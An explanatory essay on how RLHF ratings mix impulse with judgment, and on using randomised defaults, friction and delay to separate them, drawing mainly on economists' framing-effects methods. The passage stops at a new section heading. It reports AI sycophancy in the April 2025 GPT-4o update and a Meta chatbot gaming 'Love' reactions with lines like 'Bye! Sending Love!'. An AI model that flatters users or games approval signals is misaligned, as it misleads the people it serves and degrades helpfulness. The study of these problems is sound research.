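# Using defaults, friction and delay to separate impulsive from reflective human feedback for AI

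## How human feedback trains AI, and why it mixes impulse with judgment

Chatbot developers train their models partly on human reactions. People choose between two replies or press a thumbs-up button under a single reply, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the ones people approved. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who gives the feedback, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

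An impulsive response is a rating that someone gives quickly or automatically and might not give after thinking. A reflective response is the rating a person gives after considering the outputs and the reasons for and against them. The developer's log records only the click, so the two look the same. One possible way to tell them apart is to vary which answer is preselected, how much effort it takes to choose another, and how long people must wait, then see which answers change. Economists developed these methods while studying other kinds of choice. No published experiment seems to have applied the full method to ratings of AI output.

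### From a click to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which output people will prefer. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model toward the replies that scored well. RLHF is now only one part of this late stage of training. Developers also train on example answers, and on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Nobody can check a rater's click in these areas against a right answer.

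Developers collect human preferences in several forms. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a paid labeller talked with the model and chose between two answers. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors vote for one of two replies or declare a tie. Other interfaces offer a graded scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A thumbs up or down is the cheapest form, since it rates a single reply and costs the company nothing to collect. Paid annotation is the most expensive. According to Lambert, it can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and it comes with long written instructions about what counts as a good answer.

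A product can use both annotators' judgments and users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Pairwise rankings from trained annotators supplied the main reward. Smaller models predicted whether users would, for example, give a reply a thumbs up or a heart, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found these user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It ended up using only the thumbs up and the continued conversation, and only to select training examples.

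To turn votes into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a score r, and it makes the chance that reply i beats reply j depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Turned around, the formula converts a vote share into a difference in reward. If a share s of raters prefers i, then

r_i − r_j = ln( s / (1 − s) )

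An even split of votes gives a score difference of 0, a 60% share gives 0.41, a 75% share gives 1.10, and a 90% share gives 2.20. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score has no effect. Most pairs of replies get only one or a few votes, so developers train the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P(chosen beats rejected) over the whole dataset instead of computing a share for each pair. For a pair with many votes, this leads to the same log-odds figure.

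The formula rests on the assumption that each reply has an underlying strength and that votes reflect it with some noise. This noise is a mild problem because it averages out. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. Their reward model matched a single annotator's label about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Much of the apparent error was therefore disagreement among people. But an impulse that most raters share does not average out. If the same compliment charms three raters, they will all vote for the reply that contains it, and the formula will raise that reply's score as if it were of higher quality.

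### A flattering reply and a plain one

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she plans to quit her job and open a café, that her savings will cover four months of rent, and asks what it thinks. The chatbot shows her two replies, and she picks one. The flattering reply praises her courage and tells her to follow her dream. The plain reply points out that the café would have to cover its costs by the fifth month and suggests keeping some paid work until it does.

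Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 100 raters in her position each have a plan of this kind. At first sight, 60 of them pick the flattering reply, but only 40 would if they all read both replies carefully. The quick votes give the flattering reply a reward advantage of 0.41, so training on them pushes the chatbot toward flattery. The careful votes give it a disadvantage of the same size, so training on those pushes the chatbot away from flattery. Each rater in this example also wrote the prompt, so the reply flatters them personally. Whether prompt writers should also judge the replies is an open question in data collection, and Lambert mentions the worry about sycophancy as a reason to separate the two roles.

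On the same screen, a developer can change the default, the friction and the delay. A default is the answer that the system records if the rater does nothing. The flattering reply might already be ticked, so that pressing "Next" counts as a vote for it. Friction is extra effort or steps needed to give or change an answer. A rater who wants to switch to the plain reply might first have to type a sentence saying why. Delay is a required wait between seeing the outputs and answering, or between a first and a second answer. The voting buttons might stay disabled for thirty seconds, or the rater might see the same question again the next day.

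A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change a person's answer without changing what they prefer. Examples are which reply appears on the left and whether the box beside the flattering reply is already ticked, provided the rater does not care which box the designer ticked. We can observe that moving a reply from left to right changes the votes, but we have to assume that it leaves people's preferences alone. That assumption is usually safe for left and right and much less safe for other features. Lambert gives an example from reasoning models, where users may think a model is less intelligent because it answered too fast. Speed could be a frame in that case, or it could be evidence of how much work went into the answer. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes to the screen affect the way people interact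 with a model.

### When immediate approval misled training

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models then in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The company's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

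The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI describes such data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its early assessment is that several changes, each of which looked beneficial, may have made the model sycophantic only in combination. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It announced that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

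Immediate approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the new model. In a trial before launch, a small number of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers from the trial. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

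The episode is only suggestive evidence that impulse contaminates ratings. OpenAI did not publish how much the thumbs data alone changed the model, and it did not ask the users who had clicked thumbs up whether they still approved. Some of them may have wanted warm agreement and still wanted it later.

Another Meta project measured the effect of training on quick approval more cleanly, because the team did so deliberately and varied how much weight the approval had. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love", reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with the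 weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the high weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and its safety scores fell too. When trained too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping the user.

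Han and colleagues do offer a reason to take hearts seriously. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, though, and people who enjoy a product tend both to give hearts and to come back.

### Two selves and a ten-item session

A small mathematical model helps explain why more approval can go with less benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be unable to stop and hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host would not have this doubt about a bowl of salad.

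The paper models the user of a media feed, who consumes one item after another, as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the person's actual ones, though this assumption is debatable.

1. Each item is worth v̄ on average to system 2 and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere, so system 2 gains v̄ − W per item.
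2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, which the authors call the span of the content. On average it wants 1/(1−q) items.
3. After each item, system 1 goes straight on to the next with probability p, the moreishness of the content, before system 2 can intervene. This does no harm while system 2 wants to continue anyway. Once system 2 has had enough, the user stays for another p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back.

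Adding the two phases gives the expected length of a session and its expected value to the reflective self:

length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

value = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p), or 0 if this is negative

The zero is there because system 2 also decides whether the user opens the app. If system 2 foresees a loss, the user doesn't open the app, and the session length is also zero.

Three sessions, worked out here with W = 1 and v̄ = 2, all last ten items:

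| q | p | Items system 2 wants | Items after that | Length | Value before the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 5/6 | 4/5 | 6 | 4 | 10 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 8/9 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell these three sessions apart. In the top row, the user wanted all ten items. In the bottom row, she wanted two and kept going through the other eight because she could not stop. That session's value is negative for any v̄ below 5. A user who correctly foresaw a loss of 6 would not have started, so such a session happens only when system 2 misjudges how hard it will be to leave. In the middle row, even a well-informed user would open the app, knowing that four of the ten items will be a waste, because the other six are worth it.

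Optimising for engagement makes things worse. If the content in the top row becomes more moreish while span and value per item stay fixed, sessions grow from 10 items toward 20, and the value to the user falls from 10 to 0, reaching zero when p is 10/11. If moreishness increases any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when moreishness is the only thing a platform changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. Until the user leaves, the platform's charts show only growth. Moreish content is not always bad in the model, though. If items that grip system 1 are also better for system 2, engagement and value rise together for a while before diverging.

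A thumbs-up on the flattering reply is ambiguous in the same way as a long session. It may come from a rater who values encouragement, or from one who clicked before considering practical concerns such as rent.

### Whether users can steer around their own impulses

A user who knows she has a weakness for praise might refuse to reward it, to teach the system to send her something better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses game theory to study what this would take. The paper notes that training with the Bradley-Terry formula assumes consistent preferences, and then drops that assumption. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm learns to offer whatever produces the most engagement.

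In the main case there are two kinds of content, a tempting kind that holds attention for longer and a rewarding kind that is better for this user. To steer the algorithm she must turn down the tempting content, which means giving up the smaller reward it carries now in return for better offers later. When other users' habits already tilt the algorithm strongly toward temptation, this pays only if she looks far enough ahead. Her effective horizon, counted in interactions, must exceed

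r(rewarding) / ( r(rewarding) − r(tempting) )

where r is the benefit to her. If the rewarding content is worth 10 and the tempting content 8, she has to plan more than 5 interactions ahead. If the tempting content is worth 9, the figure is 10. So steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. A user below the threshold engages fully with the tempting content, and the algorithm in effect trains her. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose validating replies keep the conversation going while they put off any real progress.

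Shirali adds a button that takes an extra click and does nothing for the user except register her disinterest. A user who is happy with the tempting content has no reason to make that effort, so the click is informative. Suppose the tempting content holds attention twice as long as the rewarding kind and the effort of clicking is 1 on the same scale. The threshold in the first example then drops from 5 interactions to 3.5. Friction is useful here, but so far only in theory. The result depends on users knowing what each kind of content is worth to them and on the algorithm having a correct model of how users behave. Neither condition holds for a rater who has never noticed her own weakness for flattery.

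### What clicks alone cannot settle

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty a general name, which covers any task where the goal depends on a mental state but the data record only behaviour. It compares the task to that of a submarine commander who has no windows and must work from sonar. Sonar measures only how long echoes take to return, and converting those times to distances requires physics that relates the speed of sound to the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring mental states from behaviour similarly requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour. People overlook this because a click, unlike an echo, seems to mean something by itself.

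Collecting more data of the same kind does not separate impulse from judgment. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the scores from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The model predicted hearts very well, but that does not show what users would say about those replies on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of radiologists, who work shifts, as paid annotators do, and whose errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. An algorithm trained on their diagnoses learns the errors caused by fatigue along with the expertise. The data typically do not include the hours already worked, which would allow a correction.

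The same authors suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end, so content that draws many clicks but few complete readings deserves suspicion. They also note that giving more weight to the less automatic behaviour reduces the bias in the estimate but doesn't remove it, and that going beyond the range of behaviours in the data requires an explicit model of automaticity. Quick responses can also be better than deliberate ones when people have had long practice in a stable setting.

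Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's actions alone cannot reveal what the person wants. They describe a person using an unknown reward function, which represents what the person wants, and an unknown planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

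The paper's main contribution is to show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out contrived planners like that one. Any plausible account of a person can be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of what the account says and reliably acts against her wants. The two reversals cancel, and the behaviour is identical. The reversed account is also about as simple as the original, because a computer program needs only a few extra symbols to flip two signs. For the rater who picks the flattering reply, one account holds that she prefers flattery and chooses well, and another that she prefers plain advice and chooses badly every time. A third holds that she cares about neither and clicks on the left. Her clicks fit all three. The argument needs a reasonable way of measuring simplicity, and its further claim that the true account of a human being is more complex than the silly ones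 is a conjecture, but the basic ambiguity does not depend on either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer trying to infer what people want needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. These cannot be learned from observation, though people make them about each other all the time and often agree on them. The proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Varying the rating screen therefore doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because votes under a new default or after a delay are only more behaviour, which fits every possible set of wants until somebody adds an assumption. The definition of a frame includes one such assumption, that the rater does not care which box is already ticked.

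The café example shows how variation and assumption work together. Suppose a share h of the raters click the flattering reply on impulse. The others vote as they would on reflection, and a share g of them choose the flattering reply. Suppose too that the impulsive raters would split in the same way if they stopped to think. The developer observes a 60% vote for flattery, which means that

h + (1 − h)g = 0.6

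The 60% vote for flattery gives one equation, which cannot determine both h, the share of raters who act on impulse, and g, the share of reflective raters who prefer flattery. The vote fits h = 0 with g = 0.6, h = 1/3 with g = 0.4, and h = 0.6 with g = 0. Suppose the developer then greys out the buttons for thirty seconds for a random half of the raters, and 50% of that half vote for flattery. This adds a second equation but also a third unknown, the share of raters who still act on impulse after the wait. If the developer assumes that the wait halves the impulsive share and leaves reflective preferences unchanged, only h = 1/3 and g = 0.4 fit both results, and the flattering reply should get a reward 0.41 below the plain one. If the developer assumes instead that the wait removes impulse entirely, g is 0.5 and the two replies should get the same reward.

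## Randomising the default to find whose answers it does not move

In the café example, the developer had to guess how much impulse a thirty-second wait removes, and the answer depended on that guess. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), the economists Goldin and Reck avoid this kind of guess. They compare how similar people choose under two different defaults to work out the preferences of those whose choices the default does not change. Their examples are privacy settings and pension plans, so the rating screens here are thought experiments.

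In the 1990s, the default car insurance policy was limited in New Jersey and full in Pennsylvania. Goldin (2015) uses this example in *Which Way To Nudge?* to show why purchases can mislead about which policy drivers prefer. Some drivers may buy whichever policy is the default, just as some raters may keep whichever reply is already ticked.

### Four kinds of rater, two percentages

Suppose the café raters see the flattering reply and the plain reply with one of them already ticked, and a coin flip decides which. A vote for the flattering reply is coded as 1 and a vote for the plain one as 0. Let D = 1 when the flattering reply starts with the tick and D = 0 when the plain reply does. Each rater i has two potential answers, Y_i(1) and Y_i(0), the votes she would give when D = 1 and when D = 0. The developer sees only one of these votes and never sees Y*_i, the reply she really prefers.

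Goldin and Reck's running example is a company that wants to use its customers' data. They suppose that 40% of customers agree when they have to opt in and 65% agree when they have to opt out. Moved to the rating screen, the flattering reply gets 40% of the votes when the plain reply has the tick, and 65% when the flattering reply has it. Every rater belongs to one of four groups:

| Rater | Vote if plain is ticked, Y(0) | Vote if flattering is ticked, Y(1) | Share in the example |
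|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the flattering reply either way | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Picks the plain reply either way | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Keeps whatever is ticked | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Rejects whatever is ticked | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The first two groups are frame-consistent because the tick does not change their votes. The votes alone do not determine the shares in the last column, because four shares that add up to 100% leave three unknowns and the experiment provides only two percentages. Assuming that the last group is empty leaves two unknowns, so the shares can be calculated.

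### The four assumptions

Frame separability, which is already part of the definition of a frame, is the assumption that the tick does not change the rater's preference. In symbols, Y*_i does not depend on D. If people choose ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter, the season is not a frame, because it changes what they want. A tick could also fail this test if a rater took it as a hint that the company's experts had judged that reply better, and so thought more highly of the reply. Goldin and Reck consider the same worry about pensions, where employees might read automatic enrolment as advice. They note that if employees had read it that way, those the firm had not enrolled automatically would have shifted their savings to the default rate, but they did not. The assumption still holds if the tick makes one reply take more effort to choose, as long as the rater's view of which reply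 should win stays the same.

The tick must also be unrelated to how raters would vote, which Goldin and Reck call frame exogeneity:

(Y_i(0), Y_i(1)) ⊥ D_i

Choosing the pre-ticked reply with a fresh coin flip for each rater guarantees that ticked replies differ systematically from the others only in having a tick. If a developer instead always ticked the reply that the current reward model scores higher, the ticked replies would also differ in quality.

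The consistency principle connects votes to preferences. Define C_i = 1 − |Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)|, which is 1 for a rater who would vote the same way under both defaults and 0 for anyone else. The principle is then

if C_i = 1, then Y_i = Y*_i

Economists traditionally assume that everyone's choices reveal their preferences. Goldin and Reck assume this only of people whose choices don't change with the default. On their assumption, a rater who would pick the flattering reply whichever one was selected by default prefers it.

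Finally, frame monotonicity is the assumption that a default moves everyone it affects in the same direction:

Y_i(1) ≥ Y_i(0) for every rater

Pre-ticking the flattering reply may lead some people to choose it, but it never puts off anyone who would otherwise have chosen it, so the last row of the table is empty.

### Only a vote against the tick is informative

Half of the raters saw the plain reply ticked, and 40% of them moved the tick to the flattering reply. Raters who keep whatever is ticked or always pick the plain reply would not have done that, so these raters must pick the flattering reply either way. The other half saw the flattering reply ticked, and 35% of them moved the tick to the plain one. By the same reasoning, they pick the plain reply either way.

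A rater who leaves the tick alone could be someone who agrees with it or someone who keeps any tick. The 60% who stayed with the plain reply are a mixture of 35 who want it and 25 who would have stayed with either. Nothing in the log separates them. But the coin flip made the two halves alike on average, so the 40% found in one half and the 35% found in the other are both estimates for the whole group. Writing Ȳ(0) and Ȳ(1) for the flattering reply's vote share under each default:

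share who are frame-consistent = Ȳ(0) + 1 − Ȳ(1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

share of those who prefer the flattering reply = Ȳ(0) / (Ȳ(0) + 1 − Ȳ(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

So 75% of raters are frame-consistent, and 53% of those prefer flattery. The developer gets both numbers without learning which raters are consistent. Asking each rater twice, once under each default, would identify them, but Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see the two versions can affect their answers.

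Randomising the tick stops it from favouring either reply, but an average of all the votes still includes people who followed the tick. Goldin and Reck (2016), in *Framing Effects in Survey Research*, describe this averaging as the conventional approach in surveys and show that it gives a biased answer. The published version, *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018), goes further and concludes that the pooled average generally does not measure anything useful. With an even coin flip, people who keep any tick split their votes equally between the two replies, which pulls the average toward 50%. This hardly matters in the running example, where the average is 52.5% and the consistent raters are at 53%. The gap is larger with a stronger default. If the flattering reply gets 40% of votes without the tick and 90% with it, the pooled average is 65%, but 80% of the consistent raters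 prefer the flattering reply (0.40 / 0.50).

The estimate needs many votes. By the standard-error formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018), the 53% figure has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with 100 raters per default, too large to distinguish it from an even split. With 1,000 raters per default, the error is about 1.4 points. Most pairs of replies get far fewer votes than that, so a developer would have to pool many similar pairs, such as every pair with one flattering reply and one plain one. The result would then describe that class of comparisons and not any single pair.

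The appendix also extends the method to screens with more than two answers and to several frames at once. A developer can split a five-point scale at each point in turn and apply the formula to each resulting yes-or-no question. If both the tick and the reply's position on the screen affect votes, the developer compares the version in which both favour the flattering reply with the version in which both favour the plain one. This requires each feature to push votes in the same direction regardless of how the other is set, and a rater counts as consistent only if no combination would change her vote.

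### What the other quarter might prefer

The formula gives no information about the 25% who keep any tick. If all of them secretly prefer the plain reply, flattery has the support of 40% of all raters. If all of them prefer flattery, it has 65%. Under the four assumptions, therefore,

Ȳ(0) ≤ share of all raters who prefer the flattering reply ≤ Ȳ(1)

The width of the range equals the effect of the tick. In the example, the range is 40% to 65%, so the developer cannot tell which reply most raters prefer, even though a small majority of the consistent raters prefer flattery.

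Whether that matters depends partly on the philosophical question of whether people swayed by a pre-ticked reply have a real preference between the replies. Someone who thinks they don't can stop after measuring the consistent raters' preferences, and Goldin and Reck accept this as a legitimate end point. In an earlier essay, Goldin takes the opposite view for policymakers. A government's choice of default changes only the choices of people who follow defaults, so the government most needs to know those people's preferences. A developer training a chatbot for everyone is closer to the government's position, since people who keep whichever reply is pre-ticked will use the chatbot too.

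### When raters defy the tick

Some people react against being steered. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine being offered a workplace scheme that saved 8% of their salary each month. Some could choose to join. Others were told that the government had required employers to enrol them, but that they could opt out. More students joined by choice than stayed in when the government had enrolled them, so some apparently refused a scheme they would have chosen unprompted. The scenario was hypothetical and the pressure came from a government. In a related study on healthy eating, Israeli and American students minded less when the intervention came from an employer. A pre-ticked box on a rating screen is a much milder form of pressure, though a rater who suspects the company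 of seeking favourable ratings might still untick it on principle.

Experience can also turn people against a default. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) had online participants choose between two options 100 times. One option was already selected, and after each choice participants saw what both would have paid. For some participants the default always paid slightly more, and they kept it 89% of the time. For others it paid one point less in nine trials out of ten and ten points more in the tenth, so it was better on average but usually disappointing. They kept it only 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected without a default. Most of the change came within the first three trials.

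This result is relevant to paid raters, who also judge long series of pairs, but two differences make it less worrying. Raters can read the replies, whereas the participants knew only which option was the default. And if a coin flip decides which reply is ticked, the ticked reply is the worse one only half the time, so raters have no pattern to learn.

Suppose that a share α of raters do defy the tick. Each of them votes against it, so the formula treats them as consistent. The coin flip puts half of them under each default, where they look like lovers of flattery in one half and lovers of plain speaking in the other. This pushes the estimate toward 50%. Subtracting α from both groups of apparent consistent raters gives the true figures, worked out here for the same votes of 40% and 65%:

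| Raters who defy the tick | Truly frame-consistent | Of those, prefer the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 53% |
| 10% | 55% | 55% |
| 30% | 15% | 67% |
| 35% | 5% | 100% |

Given the votes, the share of defiers can be at most 35%. So if the formula gives a majority for flattery among consistent raters, the true majority is at least as large as the estimate. The estimated share of raters who are consistent is much less reliable, because the true share is two percentage points lower than the estimate for every percentage point of defiers.

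For the whole population, dropping monotonicity does far more damage. The bounds become

max(Ȳ(0) + Ȳ(1) − 1, 0) ≤ share of all raters who prefer the flattering reply ≤ min(Ȳ(0) + Ȳ(1), 1)

which for the running example is 5% to 100%. A reply can even win a majority under both defaults although most people prefer the other one. Take a vote for flattery of 55% when the plain reply is ticked and 60% when the flattering one is. These votes fit a population in which 25% always pick flattery, 10% always pick the plain reply, 35% keep any tick and 30% reject any tick. If everyone in the last two groups would actually rather have the plain reply, only 25% of the population prefers flattery.

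A developer can check for defiance by looking for subgroups, such as annotators late in a shift, in which pre-ticking a reply lowers its share of the vote. Any such subgroup must include some people who defy the default. Finding no such subgroup is reassuring but does not prove that there are no defiers, because people who follow the default may outnumber them in every subgroup.

### What the method found about pensions

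Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards the firm enrolled them automatically at 3% of salary unless they opted out. Under both systems it added 50 cents for every dollar they saved, up to 6% of salary. The data cover 4,185 employees hired in the year before the change and 5,702 hired in the year after it.

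The default was not randomly assigned, so the comparison relies on the two groups being alike. Goldin and Reck consider them similar, though the later group was somewhat younger and lower paid, with 37% under 30 compared with 31% in the earlier group. Enrolment rose in every subgroup they could examine, as expected under monotonicity.

Under the old default 49.1% of employees enrolled, and under the new one 85.9% did, leaving 14.1% not enrolled. The consistent share is therefore 0.491 + 0.141 = 63.2%, and of those employees 0.491 / 0.632 = 77.7% prefer to be enrolled. The estimate for all employees depends on what we assume about the 36.8% whom the default moved. All the rows below rely on the first three assumptions.

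| Further assumption | Moved employees who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| Monotonicity | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Monotonicity, and moved employees have the same preferences as consistent ones | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Monotonicity, and moved employees are no keener on enrolment than consistent ones | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Monotonicity, and preferences are the same within each group of equal income, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
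| Monotonicity, and within each group people keep the default only when they have little to gain by changing it | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The single estimate of 77.7% for all employees is hard to believe. Groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred enrolment. After adjusting for age, sex and race, people earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than people earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. If the same pattern holds within groups, employees who follow the default are less likely to prefer enrolment than consistent employees, which supports the narrower range of 49.1% to 77.7%.

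Adjusting for observed traits produces the estimate of 75.0%. Goldin and Reck calculate the preferences of consistent employees within each group, assume that the group's default-followers have the same preferences, and average the groups, weighted by size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the raters are trained annotators, whose vote for flattery rises from 35% to 40% when the tick moves to it, and half are casual users, whose vote rises from 45% to 90%. Together they give the earlier 40% and 65%. Among consistent raters, 37% of annotators (0.35 / 0.95) and 82% of casual users (0.45 / 0.55) prefer flattery. Averaging the two groups gives 59%, compared with 53% from the simple formula. The simple formula is too low because casual users, who like flattery more, also follow the tick more often and so make up less of the consistent group.

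The adjustment works only if, within each group, whether people follow the default is unrelated to their preferences. The model in the last row of the table instead assumes that employees keep the default when they are nearly indifferent. Nearly indifferent people split more evenly between the options, so under this model only 56.1% of the employees moved by the default prefer enrolling. A rater may likewise keep a pre-ticked reply because she hardly cares which reply wins.

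Recent evidence also suggests that different defaults influence different people. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a randomised survey in which Dutch respondents could keep, suspend or double their pension contributions. Making either a three-year suspension or a three-year doubling the default raised the share choosing that option by about 22 percentage points. The suspension default had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. The doubling default moved people who were patient and did not procrastinate, and especially people who were impulsive. Although the survey was about savings, it gives reason to doubt that raters who keep a pre-ticked answer are a random sample of all raters.

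### An answer can be consistent and still impulsive

A rater who glances at the first line of the flattering reply, enjoys the praise and chooses it will do so whether or not it is already ticked. She is frame-consistent, so the formula counts her vote as a real preference. The method filters out raters who hastily leave the default ticked, but not those who choose hastily between the replies.

Suppose 40 in every 100 raters pick flattery under both defaults, and 20 of those 40, but no other raters, would switch to the plain reply if they read both replies carefully. The share of consistent raters who prefer flattery on reflection would then be 20 out of 75, or 27%, instead of 53%. Flattery would still get 40% of the votes under one default and 65% under the other. More randomisation would not reveal the difference, because these 20 raters make the same mistake under both defaults.

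The opposite error is also possible, because a rater who reads both replies closely, judges them equally good and leaves the default tick in place looks like someone who did not bother. Goldin and Reck's model excludes such raters by assuming that everybody strictly prefers one option. That is a strong assumption for ratings, since some interfaces let people declare a tie. The Dutch survey is another reason not to treat people who follow defaults as the impulsive ones, since one of its defaults moved patient people too.

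Goldin and Reck illustrate the failure with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. A person chooses between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and a coin flip decides which is the default. Some people passively take the default. The others choose actively but with present bias. They discount a payment by a factor δ for each period they have to wait, and then multiply by a further factor β, below 1, if the alternative is available at once. An active person takes the larger payment only if

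smaller / larger < βδ

although by her own long-run standard she should take it whenever

smaller / larger < δ

For example, a present-biased person with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.8 values $100 next month at $76 today, so she takes $85 today instead. Judged in advance, the $100 is worth $95 and she should wait. Because she takes the $85 under either default, the formula counts it as her consistent preference. But if present bias only makes people put off the decision and stay with the default, they count as inconsistent, and the estimate for the consistent group remains sound.

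The pension data raised the same suspicion. Goldin and Reck found that in all four groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. These employees might have been short-sighted, or they might have expected to leave before the firm's contributions became theirs to keep, which took two years. Goldin and Reck compared each group's estimated preference for enrolment with the share of the group still at the firm two years later, and a straight line accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. This supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out short-sightedness, because groups that change jobs often might also be more short-sighted. With raters, there is no equally obvious record of whether voting for a flattering answer served them well.

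Goldin and Reck's remedy is to vary the timing along with the default. They would also offer the choice with both payments in the future, say $85 in twelve months or $100 in thirteen. Applying the formula separately at each timing removes the effect of the default. They could then use the remaining difference between the two results to estimate β and δ.

The rating screen then needs four versions, with either reply ticked and the vote taken either at once or the next day. Suppose the immediate votes for flattery are again 40% and 65%, and the next day's are 30% and 45%. Then 85% of the next-day raters are consistent, and 35% of those prefer flattery (0.30 / 0.85), compared with 53% of the consistent raters who vote at once. Part of that drop could come from more raters becoming consistent, since the two percentages describe different sets of people. But newly consistent raters can only add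 to the 40 in every 100 who choose flattery under both defaults, so they can't explain the fall to 30. Provided the wait makes nobody more inclined to leave a tick alone, at least 10 raters in every 100 must have switched from choosing flattery under both defaults to choosing the plain reply under both.

Those 10 raters change their answers over a day, and the four percentages do not determine which answers should train the chatbot. An economist faces the same choice in the payment example and can judge the $85 by how people discount in the moment or at a distance. Goldin and Reck allow for either view.

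## Why people keep a default, and what each reason does to the estimate

In the running example, 25 of every 100 raters keep whichever reply is already ticked. They might find switching a nuisance, fail to notice the tick, put off the decision, become attached to the ticked reply or take the tick as advice. The vote shares can be identical in all these cases, but some of the reasons break an assumption behind the formula. The reason also affects whether a kept tick reflects a near-tie, a missing answer or a sincere vote. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and other kinds of choice, such as saving, insurance, organ donation and light bulbs. Only one experiment involves ratings of AI behaviour, shown in clips of a simulated self-driving car.

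### Switching as if it had a price

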